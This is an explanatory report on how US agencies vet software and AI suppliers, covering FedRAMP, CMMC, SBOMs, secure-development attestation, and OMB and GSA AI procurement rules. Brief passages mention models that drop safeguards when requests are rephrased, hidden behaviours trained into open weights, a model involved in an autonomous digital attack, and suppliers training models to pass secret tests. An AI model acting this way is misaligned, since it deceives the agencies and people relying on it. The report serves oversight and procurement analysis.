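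FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to make their own risk decisions, not to judge whether a service is secure enough. This makes the agencies' own work more important. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found full continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most of the agencies had a monitoring plan, but staff did not always review what the providers sent. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, though GAO found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023.

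### Defence contractors who scored themselves

The Defense Department has the same problem with its contractors' own networks, which hold technical drawings and other sensitive but unclassified files. Since 2017, contractors that handle such files have had to meet 110 requirements in another NIST publication, SP 800-171. From late 2020 they also had to score their own compliance and enter the result in a department database. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points from a perfect score of 110, so the score can fall to −203.

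MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told the company that the true score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. One company can't represent all contractors, but a gap of 246 points on a 313-point scale suggests that self-reported scores may be unreliable. The 2019 audit of nine contractors also suggested this.

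The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires suppliers to have their cybersecurity checked before they can win a contract. Its first version would have required most suppliers to pass an outside audit before they could bid. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, the department revised the plan and cut the number needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085, as Schoemaker reports. Under the draft rule, the estimated yearly cost was still about $4 billion, plus $10 million for the department.

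CMMC now has three levels. Companies that hold only routine contract information check themselves against 15 basic requirements every year. Those that hold sensitive files must meet 110, and an outside firm assesses most of them. Government assessors check the small group whose files are most at risk.

The contracting rule took effect on 10 November 2025 and phases in the requirements over three years. In the first year, most new contracts called only for self-assessment. Under the rule, outside certification was due to become a normal condition for contracts involving sensitive files on 10 November 2026. The government's own assessments follow a year later, and the requirements apply in full from November 2028. It is too early to tell from contract records whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins.

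### Penalties for untrue security statements

A company that reports a false self-score can lose more than the contract, because the False Claims Act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies. Private individuals, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. This matters for security because outsiders can rarely tell when a company's statement is untrue. In 2021 the Justice Department started a programme to use the law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

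MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. Besides the score, the government alleged that the company had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. The rule for cloud services therefore affected a contractor that was not selling a cloud service.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a case about the security of the product itself. The Justice Department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 Illumina sold agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. It also alleged that the company had falsely claimed to follow recognised cybersecurity standards. The government argued that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina manager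 who brought the suit received $1.9 million.

Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The Illumina case is the closer precedent for AI, since a supplier could also misdescribe the tests it ran on a model. The statement would have to be specific, such as "we ran this test suite and the model passed", because it would be very hard to prove that "our model is safe" is a lie.

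Individuals can face criminal charges too. ProPublica reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP and hiding its defects from outside assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, says it reported the matter to the government.

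### What the assessment of an AI service leaves out

The assessment of a hosted chatbot covers hosting, access and data handling. Hosting includes how fast the provider fixes weaknesses in its computers. Access means who can log in and what each person may do. Data handling includes whether the provider encrypts an agency's prompts and keeps them apart from other customers' data. These protections matter to the Ferry Office because its prompts would contain the accident reports.

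None of the five fast-lane criteria concerns how the model behaves. A provider could meet them all with a model that invents causes for accidents, gives biased answers or drops its safeguards when a user rephrases a forbidden request. The security controls were written for information systems in general, and confirming that a server is up to date does not show whether the model's output is accurate.

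The model inside an authorized service can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that this came weeks after one of the models had been involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. An agency could have had good reason to ask about that incident before using the new models, but it could not have learned the answer from the service's FedRAMP status.

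Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model under the same name. One might run the developer's original file and another a compressed version that makes more mistakes, and both could hold a Class C certification. Security controls help a little because they make it harder for an intruder to swap or alter the file after the host has installed it, but they can't show whether the file was sound when the host downloaded it.

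Since 2 November 2026, according to FedRAMP's change log, each product page in the FedRAMP Marketplace has listed the outside resources that a service relies on and how the provider uses them. The list separates resources that have a FedRAMP certification from those that don't. If hosts named their open-weight models in these lists, the Ferry Office could check which model it was buying. It would still need test results for that model, and it would be natural to ask the host for them, since the host is the company under contract.

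## What did SBOM and secure-development rules change?

A FedRAMP assessor examines how a provider runs its service, and a FIPS laboratory tests one finished component, but neither learns much about how the supplier wrote the software or where it got the parts. After a major attack in 2020, the US government tried to address this by having suppliers sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. A supplier might also have to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in its product.

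OMB required suppliers' signed statements on secure development for most software that agencies use, then made them optional again in January 2026. SBOM tools have spread since 2021, but the SBOMs they produce are often incomplete. Nobody seems to have published evidence that the signed statements changed how suppliers write software.

### From SolarWinds to a signed form

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion that many agencies and companies used to monitor their networks. By early 2020, hackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds used to turn Orion's source code into a finished program, and they used it to add malicious code to Orion updates. SolarWinds signed and sent out the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers then broke further into a much smaller group of targets, including nine federal agencies. The US government later linked the hackers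 to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). The law firm Akin Gump described it as a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds. Section 4 dealt with the software supply chain, meaning all the companies, people and tools that contribute to a program. In a later progress report, NIST listed the problems the section addressed: too little transparency, too little attention to resisting attack, and inadequate controls against tampering.

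The order directed NIST to write guidance on secure development, the Commerce Department to define what an SBOM must contain, and OMB to make agencies follow the NIST guidance. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its "minimum elements" for an SBOM in July 2021. NIST's main document was the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of good practices.

OMB (2022) carried out its part in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a supplier's attestation that it followed NIST's guidance before using its software. The rule covered operating systems, applications, cloud services and products containing software. According to Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software*, agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and 365 days for the rest, and a supplier could offer an outside assessment instead. Agencies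 could also ask for an SBOM if they needed one. OMB therefore never made SBOMs compulsory across the government, although academic papers often describe them that way.

A second OMB memorandum, M-23-16, clarified in June 2023 that only the producer of the end product had to attest, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. If a producer could not attest, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product. Agencies did not need attestations for open-source software they obtained free of charge.

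The deadlines slipped because suppliers did not yet have a common form to sign. OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, released CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024. On the form, a senior company official stated that the company:

- built its software in secured environments, with controls such as two-step login;
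- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools;
- kept provenance records for its own code and other people's, as far as feasible;
- checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a comparable process.

The first of these addressed the SolarWinds attack most directly, because the hackers had worked through the build system.

According to the trade publication MeriTalk, agencies had six months after the form was finalized to start collecting attestations for all third-party software. That set the deadline in September 2024, a year later than OMB had first planned and 40 months after the president signed the order. The requirement was then fully in force for about 16 months.

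The government never wrote the attestation into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The executive order called for standard contract language, but the rulemaking was still open in February 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The requirement depended on OMB memoranda, so a new OMB director could end it with another memorandum.

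### How a buyer uses an SBOM

Suppose the Ferry Office bought a passenger-complaints system in 2021, written in the programming language Java, and the vendor supplied an SBOM. One entry, in the widely used CycloneDX format, might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "supplier": { "name": "Apache Software Foundation" },
  "name": "log4j-core",
  "version": "2.14.1",
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
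  "purl": "pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, a standard identifier that a program can look up in a database. NTIA's 2021 minimum had seven fields. Four of them describe a component and appear in this entry: supplier, name, version and a unique identifier. The other three, elsewhere in the file, record which components depend on which, who made the SBOM, and when. The licence was optional.

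Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed that an attacker could get the library to fetch and run code by putting a certain kind of instruction in text that Log4j recorded. On a vulnerable website, typing the instruction into a login box could be enough to take over the server. The flaw affected nearly all versions from 2.0 to 2.14.1.

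If the Ferry Office had SBOMs for all its products, a program could search them for Log4j's package URL and compare the version numbers with the affected range. It would pick out the complaints system, which uses version 2.14.1. The dependency records would show whether the vendor had included Log4j directly or as part of another component. Staff would then ask the vendor whether an attacker could reach the flaw, because a product can contain a faulty component without using the faulty part. Vendors can answer in a machine-readable notice. If the answer was yes, staff could install a fix, or disconnect the system until one was ready. Without SBOMs, they would have to ask every vendor or search every computer for a file that might be packed inside another file.

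*Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations with SBOMs could respond quickly to Log4j. The argument is reasonable, but the study did not measure how much time anyone saved. Log4j also came too early to test the federal rules. When the flaw became public, NTIA's minimum elements were five months old and OMB had not yet issued M-22-18.

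### What a correct list cannot reveal

An SBOM helps a buyer find a flaw that someone has already announced. In early 2024, Xz Utils, a free set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, had a flaw that nobody had announced. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust, had released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden back door. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. Part of the script that unpacked it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, where other programmers were most likely to look. On some Linux systems the code altered the program that handles remote logins, letting the holder of a secret key run commands on the machine.

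Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He announced it on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had spread much beyond test releases of Linux.

An SBOM made the day before Freund published his discovery would have listed xz 5.6.1 with the right name, supplier and licence. The file's fingerprint would have matched the official one, because the malicious file was the official release, and a search of vulnerability databases would have found nothing. After he published, staff could have used the same SBOM to search for the two bad versions, as they could for Log4j.

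A software bill of materials (SBOM) probably would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was inside SolarWinds's own component and a list of Orion's parts would have looked normal. The secure-development attestation form was better suited to that attack, since a supplier that actually secured its build system would have been harder to break into. The form would have done little about the xz backdoor, because xz's maintainers were volunteers and the attacker had legitimate access.

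The same limit applies to open-weight models. If someone trained a hidden behaviour into the weights before publication, a bill of materials could identify the file correctly without revealing the behaviour to a buyer.

### How many SBOMs exist, and how good are they?

Estimates of adoption vary widely with the method. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations said they were implementing SBOMs or planning to. That figure includes organisations that only had plans, and organisations interested in SBOMs may have been more likely to respond.

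Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 code repositories, mostly popular ones on the code-sharing site GitHub, for SBOM files. They excluded SBOMs made for purposes unrelated to security or licensing, such as research or test data. Only 152 repositories, about 0.6%, contained an SBOM that served a security or legal policy. About half of the 620 SBOM files came from projects written in Go, so adoption was concentrated in one programming community.

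This search provides little evidence about companies that sell to the government. M-22-18 did not apply to most of these projects, and a vendor can give an SBOM to a customer without publishing it. GitHub also lets users generate an SBOM on demand, so a project has less reason to store one.

The quality of SBOMs is easier to study, since researchers can run the tools themselves. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) generated SBOMs for 1,000 popular GitHub projects in each of ten programming languages, using GitHub's tool and three others. None of the 10,000 SBOMs from GitHub's tool met the 2021 minimum, because they all left out the supplier. The other required fields were complete except for version numbers. Every direct dependency, meaning a component that the project itself calls on, had a version number in 99% of Swift projects, but in only 41% of Java projects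 and 30% of Python projects.

When a direct dependency has no version, GitHub's tool also omits all the components that dependency relies on. Log4j, a Java library, is often included indirectly in this way, so a buyer could find no Log4j in such a list and wrongly conclude that the product was safe. Python is the main language of machine-learning software, so the gap also affects the programs that run AI models. Even so, in nearly all the languages, the lists from GitHub's tool let the researchers match more known vulnerabilities than the other tools' lists did.

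*No Edges, No Verdict* (2026) reports that 52.9% of 78,000 public SBOMs lacked the section recording which components depend on which. All of GitHub's SBOMs in the Bhuiyan study had that section. The difference probably reflects the samples, since the Bhuiyan team looked at fresh output from one tool, while the public files came from many sources. Without the section, the Ferry Office could see that a product contained Log4j but not which other component had brought it in.

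Wang and colleagues tested whether different SBOM tools list the same packages for the same software. They ran six tools on 3,287 GitHub projects written in C or C++, Java and Python, first in October 2024 and again with newer versions a year later. In the first round, a pair of tools agreed on only 8% to 13% of packages on average, depending on the language. In the second round, pairs agreed on 7% to 9%, which was not a significant change. Even the old and new versions of a single tool agreed on only about half the packages.

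The agreement figures depend partly on what counts as a match. Two tools that found the same package could count as disagreeing if they recorded its version or identifier differently. For one pair of tools on C and C++ code, agreement fell from 76% to 3% once a match required more than the same name. For most pairs, though, a looser test made little difference.

Some tools were also inaccurate. Wang and colleagues tested the tools on 100 Python projects whose real dependencies they had established. The best tool found 58.5% of the dependencies and produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. The other tools found 43% or fewer. The tools did poorly partly because the projects' developers had not recorded a version for 74% of the dependencies.

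A vendor should be able to produce a better SBOM than these outsiders, who ran tools on source code, because it knows what went into its product and can record each component while building it. Neither team examined the SBOMs that vendors gave to federal agencies, so the quality of those SBOMs is unknown.

### Did suppliers change what they do?

CISA opened an online repository for the signed forms on 18 March 2024 (CISA, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live*, 2024). The government's data catalogue lists the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* as non-public. CISA does not appear to have published how many suppliers filed a form or how many could not sign. There also seems to be no public record of an agency dropping a product because of what it learned from a form.

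A count of signers would only partly show whether the form worked, because a company that already followed the practices could sign without changing anything, and a careless one could sign without reading closely. CISA could have chosen some signers at random and checked their development systems, much as the Defense Department's 2019 audit did with contractors' networks. If CISA did this, it has not made the results public.

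Some suppliers may have become more careful because a company could be sued under the False Claims Act if its official signed a false form. The settlements with MORSECORP and Illumina don't show whether this happened, because the conduct in both cases came before the form existed.

The evidence of change is better for tools. GitHub and Microsoft both offer free SBOM generators, and CISA says SBOM tools have advanced far beyond those available in 2021. Federal interest may well have encouraged this, but it was not the only influence. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and German, Indian and Japanese authorities have also published SBOM guidance. No study separates the effect of US purchasing from these other influences.

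### Why OMB withdrew the rule

OMB director Russell Vought rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), he called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

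Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and each must now develop its own assurance policy based on its risks. They may still use the attestation form and may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. Vought told agencies that require SBOMs for cloud services to ask for one that covers the running system, so that a provider cannot submit a list from a test version instead. The 2021 executive order remained in force.

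The word "unproven" was accurate, given the lack of published results. But OMB had run the programme with CISA, which held the forms, so the government was best placed to test it. Vought gave no figures for the burden and no evidence that the form had failed. The old rule did omit hardware, but OMB could have added it without dropping the software requirements.

Reactions were mixed. In the trade-press article *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, one critic pointed out that OMB dismissed attestation to NIST's framework as unproven, then linked to the same framework as a resource for agencies. The critic conceded that the value of self-attestation was debatable. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust was closer to OMB's view, calling M-22-18 a "knee-jerk reaction" that made software producers liable before anyone had established which practices produce better software.

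Lawyers for contractors mostly regretted the loss of a single standard. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) described the common form as one of the few standardised cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors at every agency. Morrison Foerster (2026) expected more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a supplier able to sign the common form might not be able to sign an agency's own version. These complaints are about the burden of dealing with many sets of rules, and they don't establish that the uniform rule made anyone safer.

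Uniform requirements also matter to a small buyer. Under the old rule, the Ferry Office could get a form from a large software company because every other agency needed the same one. Now it has to decide what to ask for and persuade the company to agree. Its simplest option is to ask for the old form, which many suppliers have presumably already completed. An agency with more staff might use its new freedom to examine its riskiest software more closely than the form required. Mayer Brown wrote in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* that it remained to be seen how the change would affect agencies' security requirements.

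Six months after the withdrawal, CISA and 17 other US and foreign agencies published a new baseline for agencies that want SBOMs, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. The new fields include the component's licence, its fingerprint and a digital signature by whoever made the SBOM. SBOMs should now cover indirect dependencies as well as direct ones, and their makers should state what they do not know. The agencies noted that the document creates no new requirements.

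The agencies also wrote that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", because the tools have improved since 2021. The findings of Wang and colleagues, whose second round was in October 2025, give buyers little reason to expect that. A signature proves who made a list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete. The agencies left checks of accuracy and completeness outside the minimum elements, and TechInformed, a technology news site, pointed out in its headline that the guidance has no test for missing components. They did suggest a method that the Ferry Office could use, which is to run a scanning tool over the installed program and ask the vendor about any component that the scanner finds and the SBOM omits.

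## What do government buyers now ask of AI suppliers?

OMB issued three memoranda on AI in the ten months before it withdrew its software rules. In October 2026, GSA issued an AI clause for the contracts it runs. Under the memoranda and the clause, US agencies ask suppliers for a lot of data protection, a fair amount of documentation, much less test evidence, and almost no proof of where a model came from.

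### Three memoranda from OMB

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-21, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. They must stop using any system that still falls short unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

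The Ferry Office's summaries of accident reports probably would not count as high-impact if investigators still read the full reports. If the Office used a model to rank ferries by risk and inspected only those at the top of the list, that use probably would count as high-impact.

These duties fall on the agency, not the supplier. An agency that cannot examine a vendor's model directly has to test it another way, such as by asking it questions and studying the answers, or by sending the vendor test data and getting the results back. Open-weight models give agencies a better option because their staff can download the weights and run the tests themselves.

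OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), numbered M-25-22, came out on the same day and covers buying. It applies to purchases that agencies have advertised since about the start of October 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also avoid depending on one vendor, so contracts should let them take their data elsewhere. OMB told agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States.

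The main aim of both memoranda was faster adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow progress largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". That helps explain why OMB put so few safety duties on suppliers.

In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, its memorandum on truth-seeking and neutrality. It requires every vendor of a language model to supply a use policy, guidance, a model card and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies that decide they need more can also ask how the vendor trained the model and how the model scored on tests for bias and accuracy. An agency that asks only for the minimum gets the test scores that the developer chose to put on the card.

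Merve Hickok, writing for Lawfare in March 2026, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts weak scrutiny. The first criticism is persuasive because defence contractors' checks of their own networks turned out badly. Self-evaluation is less of a problem for a language model than for a computer network, though, because an agency can cheaply repeat a vendor's test if the vendor describes the method. The second criticism is harder to answer, since many agencies signed their AI contracts before the memorandum took effect.

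OMB exempted national security systems, free open-source licences, contractors' own back-office use, and agencies' work on developing public methods for testing AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, M-26-04 applies alongside the two earlier memoranda, so one purchase can fall under all three.

### How GSA's clause changed between drafts

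GSA's clause puts duties directly on suppliers for a large share of federal purchases, because agencies across the government buy through GSA's contracts.

GSA published the first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It was intended for the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main programme of long-term contracts with approved sellers of commercial products. The draft covered every kind of AI and banned all foreign systems, including any component developed by a non-US entity. Taken literally, this would have excluded open-weight models from China and Europe, and perhaps American products that contained a component of one. The contractor was also responsible for any outside company whose AI it used, whether or not that company was a subcontractor. If the government ended a contract because a model broke the neutrality and truthfulness principles,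 the contractor owed reasonable decommissioning costs, without a cap.

GSA (2026) took comments until 3 April and told suppliers not to expect a formal response. Industry objected strongly, and on 17 June GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026). The revision covered only language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to suppliers. The revision let them leave trade secrets out of their documentation, capped their decommissioning costs, and required the government to give them written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating for cause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins,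 2026) explains that GSA also dropped a term barring models from refusing lawful requests based on their developers' policies, and softened the ban on foreign AI.

GSA's June requirements still had to reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might have no part in the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for more time to comply (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

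GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause in a memo that it updated on 28 September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers can also add it to existing ones. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which covers a whole category of contracts. A formal rulemaking is due to follow, with another round of public comment. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

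The table shows how the main terms changed. Details of the June limits on foreign AI come from PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), an automated summary of the notice.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys and that handle its data |
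| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US companies, and a ban on components under the control of adversary governments | Limits on foreign control, which contractors need not pass down for some open models |
| Companies below the main contractor | Main contractor answers for all outside AI providers | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
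| Suspension of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | "Reasonable" costs, no cap | Up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the order |

The terms most relevant to safety changed less than those on foreign AI and liability. The final text keeps the March draft's seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, trial period for replacement models and government right to run its own tests. GSA did soften the wording on tests. The March draft required contractors to provide tools that would let the government run its benchmarks automatically, while the final clause requires them to make "best efforts" to do so.

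### What the final clause requires

Suppose the Ferry Office orders a hosted chatbot through a GSA contract in December 2026, and the host runs an open-weight model.

The clause applies because the Office is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and because the Office's accident reports will go into that model. It would also apply to a word processor with a built-in assistant if the assistant were a material feature and the Office used it on government data. It would not apply if the host used a chatbot only for its own internal work. A contracting officer can still include the clause in such a contract, because it would have no effect there. Where the clause applies, it overrides the host's terms of service, including any that an employee accepts by clicking a button.

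If the host discovers a material violation of the clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. Copying the accident reports to a server that the contract does not allow would probably be a violation. A chatbot inventing the cause of a collision probably would not be, because the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give factual answers. The Office will therefore learn mainly about breaches of the clause from these notices, and much less about models that behave badly.

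The contractor must give separate notice, within seven calendar days, of any change to the model that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, the reason for it, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the evaluation found. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the buyer may get no warning beforehand.

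A contractor that doesn't look for problems won't identify any to report. For example, a host might replace the original weights with a compressed copy to save money, and the copy might follow forbidden requests more often. If the host reruns its safety tests, it has to report the result, but if it only checks that the service is faster and cheaper, the Office may not find out. The Energy Department's clause is stricter because it requires advance notice of material changes and yearly checks.

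When a contractor retires or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. This is one of the more useful terms for safety, because the Office could run its old accident reports through both models and compare the summaries before it has to switch. If the model's developer decides on the retirement, however, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access. Zava gives the example of a model whose retirement Anthropic announced 61 days ahead. The Office is in a stronger position with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded, and another host could keep running them.

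The government also has the right to run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Officials may test the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, so the results would apply to the host's compressed copy and not just to the developer's original file. Under the March draft, the test questions were government data, and GSA did not have to show them to the contractor. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass the tests without making the model better. These assessments depend on agencies having staff who can design and run them.

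GSA also asks for a record of what a system did. Many AI products now work as agents, which take a series of steps, such as searching files and calling other programs, before they answer. If a product performs and records such steps, the contractor must give the government a summary of them, including which model handled each request, which sources the system consulted and which people had access to review the exchange. According to Zava, GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would still help the Ferry Office work out why an agent had attached the wrong vessel's inspection history to a report. If a product lacks one of these functions when the contract starts, the contractor can develop it on a best-effort basis and offer an interim substitute.

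The rules on data are more exact. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it built specially for the government, and document the deletion. GSA names fine-tuned model weights, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), indexes and caches, along with all copies and backups. Fine-tuned weights are included because a model can memorise parts of its training examples. If the host had fine-tuned the open-weight model on the Office's reports, someone might later get passengers' names out of it. The host could keep the original weights, which never contained the Office's data.

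The government can suspend use of the model at any time. It can also terminate the contract for cause and recover part of the cost of removing the system. If the Office's order was worth $200,000 and decommissioning cost $80,000, the contractor would owe at most $50,000 under the 25% cap, and the Office would pay the remaining $30,000. The cap makes the penalty predictable for a small supplier, but a supplier whose cheap product is built deeply into an agency's work can cause costs far larger than it has to pay.

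Reactions to the final text were fairly warm. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it a significant improvement on the earlier drafts and a stronger basis for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could keep technology companies out of the government market. The commenters in Will's article argued mostly about data and what counts as ideological content, and said little about whether GSA should make suppliers prove that a model is safe.

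### Which kinds of evidence the rules produce

The table sorts the main duties in the three memoranda and the GSA clause. It leaves out terms on price, ownership and switching suppliers. It also leaves out the duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy, because that duty concerns the model itself and produces no evidence about it.

| Kind | Duty | Rule | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterwards | M-25-21 | Agency must do it, unless it gets a waiver |
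| Evaluation | Give test results beyond those on the card | M-26-04 | Only if the agency asks |
| Evaluation | Let the government run its own tests on the live system | GSA clause | Firm right, but best efforts on tools |
| Evaluation | Offer a replacement model for trial | GSA clause | Reasonable efforts |
| Documentation | Supply a use policy, user guidance, a card and a way to report bad outputs | M-26-04 | Firm |
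| Documentation | Supply further documents and describe testing methods | GSA clause | On request |
| Documentation | Report changes that weaken guardrails or worsen outputs within seven days | GSA clause | Firm once the contractor identifies the change |
| Documentation | Report material violations within 72 hours | GSA clause | Firm |
| Documentation | Pass on a developer's retirement notice within five business days | GSA clause | Firm |
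| Documentation | Summarise the steps the system took | GSA clause | Only for steps the system performs and records |
| Documentation | Show compliance through subcontract terms, attestations and records of checks on subcontractors | GSA clause | Firm |
| Provenance | Favour AI developed and produced in the US | M-25-22 | Agency must do it where it can |
| Provenance | Answer questions about training abroad and about changes to another company's model | M-26-04 | Only if the agency asks |
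| Provenance | Keep to limits on foreign control | GSA clause | Firm, with exceptions for some open models |
| Data protection | Do not train commercial models on non-public agency data | M-25-22 | Firm without the agency's consent |
| Data protection | Limit service providers' access to what the contract needs | GSA clause | Firm |
| Data protection | Delete data and fine-tuned weights, and document it | GSA clause | Firm |

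Data protection requirements are the strongest group. A contractor controls its own servers, so it can promise to delete a file and an agency can hold it to that promise. Suppliers also have less reason to resist these requirements because business customers commonly ask for similar terms. GSA could therefore name specific items and demand written proof.

The requirements on provenance are the weakest. They deal almost entirely with nationality: where a company trained a model, where it is incorporated and which government could give it orders. These are reasonable security questions, but none of the rules requires a supplier to provide the fingerprint of the weights or a record of every model from which its own is derived. An American host could fine-tune a model from an unknown uploader and report its own changes if an agency asked, but be unable to say what the uploader had done.

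The evaluation requirements are weaker than they look in the table. Agencies, not suppliers, have the firm duty to test, and only for high-impact uses. GSA has not set a minimum score or a common set of tests, so two agencies could test the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions. GSA's clause lists "safety" as a subject of assessment alongside bias and truthfulness, but doesn't specify a test for it. An agency could reasonably take it to mean whether the chatbot gives out dangerous instructions. A safety researcher might also want to know whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether a few hours of fine-tuning would remove its safeguards, but these rules don't require anyone to find out.

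Documentation is better, though suppliers provide the most informative parts only when an agency asks, and an overworked contracting officer may never ask. A small agency could address this by putting its standard questions in the solicitation, so that every bidder answers before the award, when the agency has the most bargaining power.

### What Congress has proposed for defence buyers

The Defense Department buys some of the most powerful models, but OMB's memoranda do not cover the department's national security systems. In 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put AI on its classified networks.

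In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the defence department to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. It also called for security requirements for companies that supply advanced AI and barred models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

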